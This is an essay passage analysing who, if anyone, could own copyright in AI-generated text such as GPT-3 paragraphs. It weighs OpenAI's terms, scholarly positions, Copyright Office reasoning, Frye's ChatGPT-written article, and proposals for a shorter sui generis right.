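In the bee article, four paragraphs came from GPT-3 and the user corrected only their grammar. Under American law those paragraphs have no owner, but several parties could claim a share of them: the user who asked for them, the user's employer, OpenAI, and the writers whose texts trained the model. Legal scholars have argued about such claims since the 1980s. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office advised Congress against creating a new right in machine-made material.

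### What OpenAI's terms can give the user

OpenAI gives up any claim to the output by contract. In its March 2023 terms, when customers could still use GPT-3, it assigned the user "all its right, title and interest" in the output if the user complied with the terms. In terms effective from January 2024, it agreed that the user owns the output "as between you and OpenAI", and assigned the user its own interest, "if any".

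The last two words matter because an assignment transfers only what the person making it has. Someone who signs over all their interest in a house they never owned gives the buyer nothing, and OpenAI likewise cannot pass on a copyright in a paragraph that has no author. The phrase "as between you and OpenAI" reflects the rule that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The user can enforce the terms against OpenAI, but not against a website that copies the paragraph from the user's blog.

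The assignment could have more effect in the UK. If a British court decided that section 9(3) made OpenAI the author of a user's text, OpenAI would have a copyright to assign.

In the United States, OpenAI would have a weak claim even without the contract. Grimmelmann's *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (2016) describes a program that shows the same fifteen-second firework display whenever someone presses the space bar. The programmer is the author of the display because the user adds nothing to it. OpenAI's engineers are in a different position because they could not have known that anyone would ask about bees, and the lion's share test would not obviously help them either.

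Ginsburg and Budiardjo point out in *Authors and Machines* that a company can use patents, trade secrets and contracts to control access to its machine and restrict what its customers do with the output, but none of these stops a third party from copying the output. Technical locks don't solve the problem, because the American law against breaking them covers only locks that protect copyrighted works. The law would probably protect a publisher who locked up the bee article, since it also contains 350 words written by a human, but it would not help one who locked up raw GPT-3 text.

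### Does the computer raise a new question?

Grimmelmann thinks that computer-generated works need no rules of their own. He considers five features that might set them apart: they exist in digital copies, people make them with computers, programs follow explicit rules to produce them, a programmer and a user both contribute, and the same input can give different results. He finds older examples of every feature that seems to cause difficulty. A musical game from 1792, doubtfully attributed to Mozart, let players compose minuets by rolling dice. It had explicit rules, a designer, a player and a random result, and nobody seriously credited the dice with composing the minuets.

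He therefore treats the programmer and the user as successive contributors to a work. Depending on what each did, the copyright may belong to the programmer, the user, both or neither. For example, if someone opens Microsoft Word and immediately prints the empty document, neither they nor Microsoft holds copyright in the blank page.

This is a sensible way to treat an edited draft, because the court looks at what each person contributed. But it leaves more unexplained with GPT-3 than with the programs of 2016. In most of Grimmelmann's examples, the expression in the finished work comes from either the programmer or the user. In the bee article, a court could credit everyone with their own words and still have 400 words credited to no one.

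Ginsburg and Budiardjo define authorship as conception plus execution. Conception means a detailed creative plan, and execution means control over the process that turns the plan into a fixed work. In Saint-Exupéry's story, for example, the Little Prince orders a stranded pilot to draw him a sheep. The boy supplies only a general idea, so the pilot is the author. If the boy gives the same order to a machine, there may be no author.

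On their account, a machine-made text has no author if the designer could not anticipate the text, the user did not control how the machine produced it, and the two did not work together on it. They imagine a newspaper that buys plain reports from a news agency and has a machine rewrite them in the newspaper's style. The editors don't control the rewriting and the programmers don't know what the reports will say, so nobody is the author of the articles. The example dates from 2019, before GPT-3, but any newspaper can now do this with a chatbot.

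They also asked whether the designer and the user could be joint authors, each supplying what the other lacks. They concluded that this would strain the Copyright Act, because collaborators respond to each other's work and a designer who finished years earlier cannot respond to a user. Joint authorship would also be awkward because co-owners must share their licensing income, so any user who licensed out a GPT-3 article would owe OpenAI part of the fee unless they had agreed otherwise.

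One of their comparisons fits GPT-3 poorly. They liken a user who keeps refining a request to the reader of a choose-your-own-adventure book, who can only reach endings already in the book, but nobody wrote GPT-3's possible outputs in advance. Their conclusion still holds for unedited sentences, because the user does not control the wording. An editor who rewrites a sentence plans and writes the new wording, and so easily passes their test.

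### Should the user own the text anyway?

Pamela Samuelson's *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986) made an early and influential case for giving ownership to the user. As Ginsburg and Budiardjo explain, she accepted that a user might not contribute enough to be an author in the traditional sense, but thought policy reasons justified giving the user the rights anyway. The user is the person who "most immediately caused the work to be brought into being". The programmer has already been rewarded through selling or licensing the program, while the user decides whether the result reaches the public.

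Samuelson's position had support from the law on works made for hire. In *Initial Comments in Response to August 30, 2023 Notice of Inquiry*, a submission to the Copyright Office, Tang, Karanicolas and colleagues describe how scholars have used that law to argue that someone can hold the copyright in a work because they caused it to exist, even if they did not create it. That argument is much weaker now that the D.C. Circuit has held, in Thaler's case, that an employer's rights depend on a human having created the work first.

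Ginsburg and Budiardjo object that treating the user as the author would make the law inconsistent. If you ask a poet for a poem about the moon in iambic pentameter, the poet is the author and you own nothing. If sending the same request to an algorithm made you the author, you would get a copyright for a contribution that did not entitle you to one when a poet wrote the poem.

This is a good reason not to call the user an author under the present Act, but a weaker reason for Congress not to give the user some other right. Giving you the human poet's copyright would take something from the poet, whereas giving the user a right in the algorithm's poem would not take authorship from anyone.

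Grimmelmann makes a similar point about a composer who rolls dice to choose notes under a scheme of her own. She does not control how the dice fall, but he considers it a "harmless fiction" to treat her as the author of the whole piece, because no one else has a claim to it and anyone who likes the idea can roll again and get different music. He thinks the fiction breaks down when one person designs the process and another uses it, because either of them might then own the result.

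OpenAI's terms largely settle that competition, so one could try to revive the fiction for GPT-3's users. But the composer has a better claim than most of them, because she devised the scheme that turns dice into notes. The fiction is also less certain to be harmless for GPT-3's users. If many people ask for a short article on beekeeping, some of the articles will share nearly identical sentences. Independent creation is not infringement, but each user might have to prove that they had not copied another's article.

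By 2023 Samuelson wanted more from the user than she had earlier, in the submission on detailed prompts that she wrote with Sprigman and Sag. The U.S. Copyright Office lists that submission among those that opposed a special right in AI output.

### Employers and the writers of the training texts

An employer can claim what a staff editor contributed, but not the paragraphs the editor left alone. The scholar Annemarie Bridy proposed a way around this, which Tang and colleagues describe as a legal fiction that treats the software as its coder's employee. After Thaler's case, a court is unlikely to adopt it without a new statute. A freelance editor usually owns their edits until they sign them over, so a publisher without a written agreement may not own even the human part of the text.

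The writers whose work trained GPT-3 own nothing in a text that reproduces none of their words, and they are not its joint authors, because they never intended to merge their writing with the user's. If the draft does reproduce a protected passage, the editor's own rights may be affected, because Grimmelmann explains that unlawful revisions of another person's work may get no copyright. For example, an editor might polish a scene that GPT-3 closely retold from a living novelist's book, without recognising the source. If that use is unlawful, the editor may have no copyright in the polished scene, however original the polishing. The rule does not affect the parts of the text that use nothing of the novelist's.

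### The AI as the rightful author

*AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art* (Motoarcă, 2024) reaches the same result as the Copyright Office but rejects most of its reasoning. The article starts from the claim that the US Constitution allows only actual authors to be the first owners of a copyright. It identifies two conceptions of authorship in the case law, "basic" and "overseer", and argues that programmers, data owners and users satisfy neither. On this argument, only the AI qualifies as an author, so if anyone is entitled to the copyright, the AI is.

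The D.C. Circuit has since rejected machine authorship in Thaler's case, but Motoarcă never wanted machines to hold copyrights. Motoarcă concludes that AI-generated works should stay in the public domain for now because they are "pseudo art". They may look exactly like human works, but they lack the historical character of traditional art.

Motoarcă's example is "The Forgotten Melody", a short story about a girl who finds an old piano in an attic. ChatGPT wrote it when asked for a titled story of no more than 150 words. Motoarcă suggests that on some plausible views of what makes something a short story, this one would be gibberish, even though it reads like a weak fairy tale.

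The argument is narrower than its conclusion might suggest, because Motoarcă limits it to artistic works and takes no position on journal articles, news stories or computer code. It therefore does not apply to the Guardian's column or the article about bees. Copyright also protects manuals and maps, which need not be art, so a lack of artistic history is no reason to leave a machine-written manual free to copy. Editing complicates the argument too, because a story that someone has cut and reworked for a purpose has acquired some human history, even if a model wrote most of its sentences.

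### An article that ChatGPT wrote in its own defence

Brian L. Frye, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, tested these questions by publishing a machine draft almost untouched. *Apologia Pro Plagio Suo* (2025), whose title means "a defence of his plagiarism", describes how he made it. On 28 October 2023 he asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a law review article criticising the copyright lawsuits against generative AI. The results were unconvincing, so he outlined a conventional article and wrote a separate prompt for each part. He revised most of the prompts until he got a usable answer, then combined the answers and added a title, headings and footnotes without changing a word of ChatGPT's text.

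The article appeared under Frye's name, with a note that ChatGPT had produced the text. Because of the note, the byline misleads nobody, but it does not make Frye the author of the sentences under copyright law.

Three days after starting the project, Frye applied to register the text and headings. He told the Copyright Office that he had used ChatGPT and claimed only what he had added. About a month later the Office refused, because he had used the Single Application, a form for one work by one author, and part of the work was AI-generated. Frye replied in the published article that this must be wrong, because the Office says an AI cannot be an author, which left him as the only possible author.

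Frye's logic is sound, although the Office's guidance told applicants with AI material to use a different form, the Standard Application. He thought it was funnier to preserve the mistake than to correct it, so he did not appeal, and the Office never decided whether his arrangement was original.

Five months later the Copyright Office registered Elisa Shupe's arrangement of text by ChatGPT, which suggests that Frye might have succeeded with the right form. Frye chose the topics and their order, and ChatGPT wrote the text to fit. But he called his outline conventional, and a conventional order is poor evidence of originality. The headings would add little, since copyright doesn't protect short phrases. Frye himself called the result "remarkable only in its mediocrity".

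### Would protection give people more to read?

The most common argument for protecting machine-made works is that protection would lead to more of them. Supporters told the U.S. Copyright Office that this would benefit the public, and that the Constitution's aim of promoting progress should adapt to new technology. The argument is most persuasive for text that is expensive to prepare and easy to copy. Ginsburg and Budiardjo contrast music generated for one film, which is of little use to anyone else, with computer-generated news reports, which a competitor could reprint immediately. A publisher might not pay to gather and check the data behind such reports if it could not stop competitors from reprinting them.

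The U.S. Copyright Office was not persuaded that anyone needs copyright in AI output as an incentive. AI developers already have patents, trade secrets, copyright in their software, outside funding and the advantage of being first, and their systems spread rapidly without clear protection for the output. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that the hope of copyright in model output drives hardly any innovation in the field. Tang and colleagues added that users don't need the incentive either, because generating a text costs them almost nothing.

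The Office also feared that protection would help machine-made works flood the market, so that human authors would earn less and write less, and readers would find it harder to discover good work. Universal Music Group had estimated there were 170 million AI-generated music tracks, which threatened to dilute human musicians' royalties. The Office noted that AI developers need human writing too, since models reportedly get worse when they train on machine-made text.

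The evidence about developers is strong, but it does not settle the question for the publisher with the news reports, who sells text rather than software. The 170 million tracks support the Office's position by showing that people will generate vast amounts of material without a clear right to own it. They also weaken that position by showing that refusing protection does not prevent this. Protection would increase the volume only if it made machine-made works more profitable, which is likely but hard to measure.

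Ginsburg and Budiardjo concluded in 2019 that it would be premature to design a new right without empirical evidence that someone needs it. That is still the better view, because copyright restricts what everyone else may write and publish. People who want a new restriction should have to show what the public would gain.

### Writers with disabilities

Elisa Shupe was among several people who told the Office that AI had helped them create despite a disability. Her lawyers, from a clinic at Brooklyn Law School, argued more generally that protection would allow more people with physical and cognitive disabilities to create. This argument is serious because someone who cannot write polished prose without a model may have as much to say as anyone else.

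The U.S. Copyright Office answered that existing law protects such authors when AI assists their expression instead of supplying it. Its example was a song by the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded the song, and Travis's team used an AI model built from Travis's old recordings to change Dupré's voice into Travis's. The result kept Dupré's phrasing and rhythm, and the Office registered it.

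This was an easy case, since a human had sung every line. A closer equivalent in prose would be a writer who dictates rough sentences and has a model correct them without obscuring the writer's own expression. The Office's answer does not help someone who can supply ideas but not sentences. Protecting that person's text would mean either giving every user the same right or having the Office decide whose disability was serious enough, and neither is attractive.

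### Foreign competition and legal certainty

Some commenters warned that the United States would fall behind if other countries protected AI output and it did not. One predicted that the production of valuable culture would move abroad, and that cheap foreign AI content would displace American artists anyway. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that the country is bound by its own Constitution whatever others decide, and that no large difference in protection between countries had yet emerged.

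The second reply is questionable because the court in *Li v. Liu* gave a Chinese user a copyright that the Office would probably have refused. A better answer, which the commenters overlooked, is that copyright mostly depends on where the copying happens. An American publisher can try to enforce rights in China under Chinese law, and a Chinese publisher would face the human authorship requirement in an American court. A company would therefore gain very little by moving the writing abroad.

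Businesses also asked for certainty. Microsoft and GitHub argued that works made with AI tools are less commercially viable if nobody knows whether copyright protects them. Other commenters said that authors could not tell whether they owned their work, could license it or could rely on a registration. The Copyright Office sympathised but did not recommend legislation. It said that whether a work qualifies depends on how someone made it, so a statute could not make the rule much clearer, and that the courts would provide guidance case by case.

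This is right about originality, but Congress could adopt a different kind of clear rule. Ryan Abbott proposed a presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of whatever it generates. That rule would be easy to apply, but OpenAI would initially own an enormous amount of text that its customers had requested, and the customers would depend on its terms of use to gain ownership.

Tang and colleagues, by contrast, asked Congress to state that AI-generated works have no copyright and that no amount of prompting can change this. But they allowed that extensive human editing might be enough for copyright, so their rule would settle the status of prompts and still leave people who edit machine drafts as uncertain as before.

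### A shorter right for machine-made text

In *My Own Three Hands* (Gates, Backman and colleagues, 2025), the transcript of a conference panel, the legal scholar and musician Zachary Cooper called trying to separate human from machine contributions a waste of time. He said people use AI in countless ways, and the authorities can only track them or trust them. Tracking would put artists under surveillance, while relying on trust fails when someone finds 300 pictures on an old hard drive and can't remember how they made each one. Cooper thinks the real problem is scale, because one person could get protection for an enormous number of works with very little effort.

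Dori Hanswirth, a copyright lawyer on the same panel, replied that the Copyright Office does not expect artists to record every use of Photoshop and is concerned with platforms that generate the work themselves. That distinction is harder to apply to prose, because a writer may use the same chatbot to correct a comma and to draft a chapter.

A special (*sui generis*) right for machine-made text might make the separation less important. It would last for a shorter time than copyright and give its owner fewer powers. Congress created special rights for computer chip layouts in 1984 and boat hull designs in 1998, but the U.S. Copyright Office thought there was too little experience with either to draw lessons for AI. Most commenters who discussed the idea opposed it, and in a 2024 survey most EU member states saw no need for additional protection.

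Ukraine's 2023 copyright law created a right in what it calls non-original objects generated by computer programs. These are outputs that a program forms without a person's direct participation and that differ from existing objects of the same kind. Either the program's owner or its lawful user may hold the right, which lasts 25 years from the start of the year after the program generated the object. It includes no moral rights, such as the right to be named. Works that people create with the help of computers remain under ordinary copyright.

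If American law had the same rule and the user of the bee article held both rights, a website that copied any paragraph without permission in the first 25 years would infringe one right or the other, even if GPT-3 wrote that paragraph. The user could stop the copying without proving who wrote which sentence. This would solve the practical problem for most articles, because few have any commercial value after 25 years.

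A court would still have to separate the human text from the machine text once the shorter right had ended, or if the case involved moral rights. It would also have to decide who held the special right. Ukraine's list includes both the program's owner and its user, which could lead to the dispute between OpenAI and its customers that OpenAI's terms now avoid.

Lightly edited text might also qualify for neither copyright nor the special right. The user who corrected the grammar of GPT-3's paragraphs did too little for copyright, but a copier could argue that the corrections were direct human participation, which would rule out the special right. The obvious reply is that the program had already formed the paragraphs when the user corrected them. That reply is weaker for a text that a person and a model wrote together, a few words at a time.

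In exchange for this convenience, the public would lose the free use of machine-made text for 25 years. Cooper's problem of scale would also get worse, because a company could generate millions of articles and demand money from anyone who published something similar. Charging a fee to register each text would discourage this, but it would also burden ordinary writers. The campaign group Public Knowledge told the U.S. Copyright Office, however, that a special right could come with cheaper registration and looser requirements for recording which parts AI had produced.

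Under present American law, an applicant who discloses four GPT-3 paragraphs gives up every claim to them. A special right that protected such text for 25 years would at least give applicants less reason to lie, though some would still be tempted to say that they had written everything themselves, because ordinary copyright lasts much longer.
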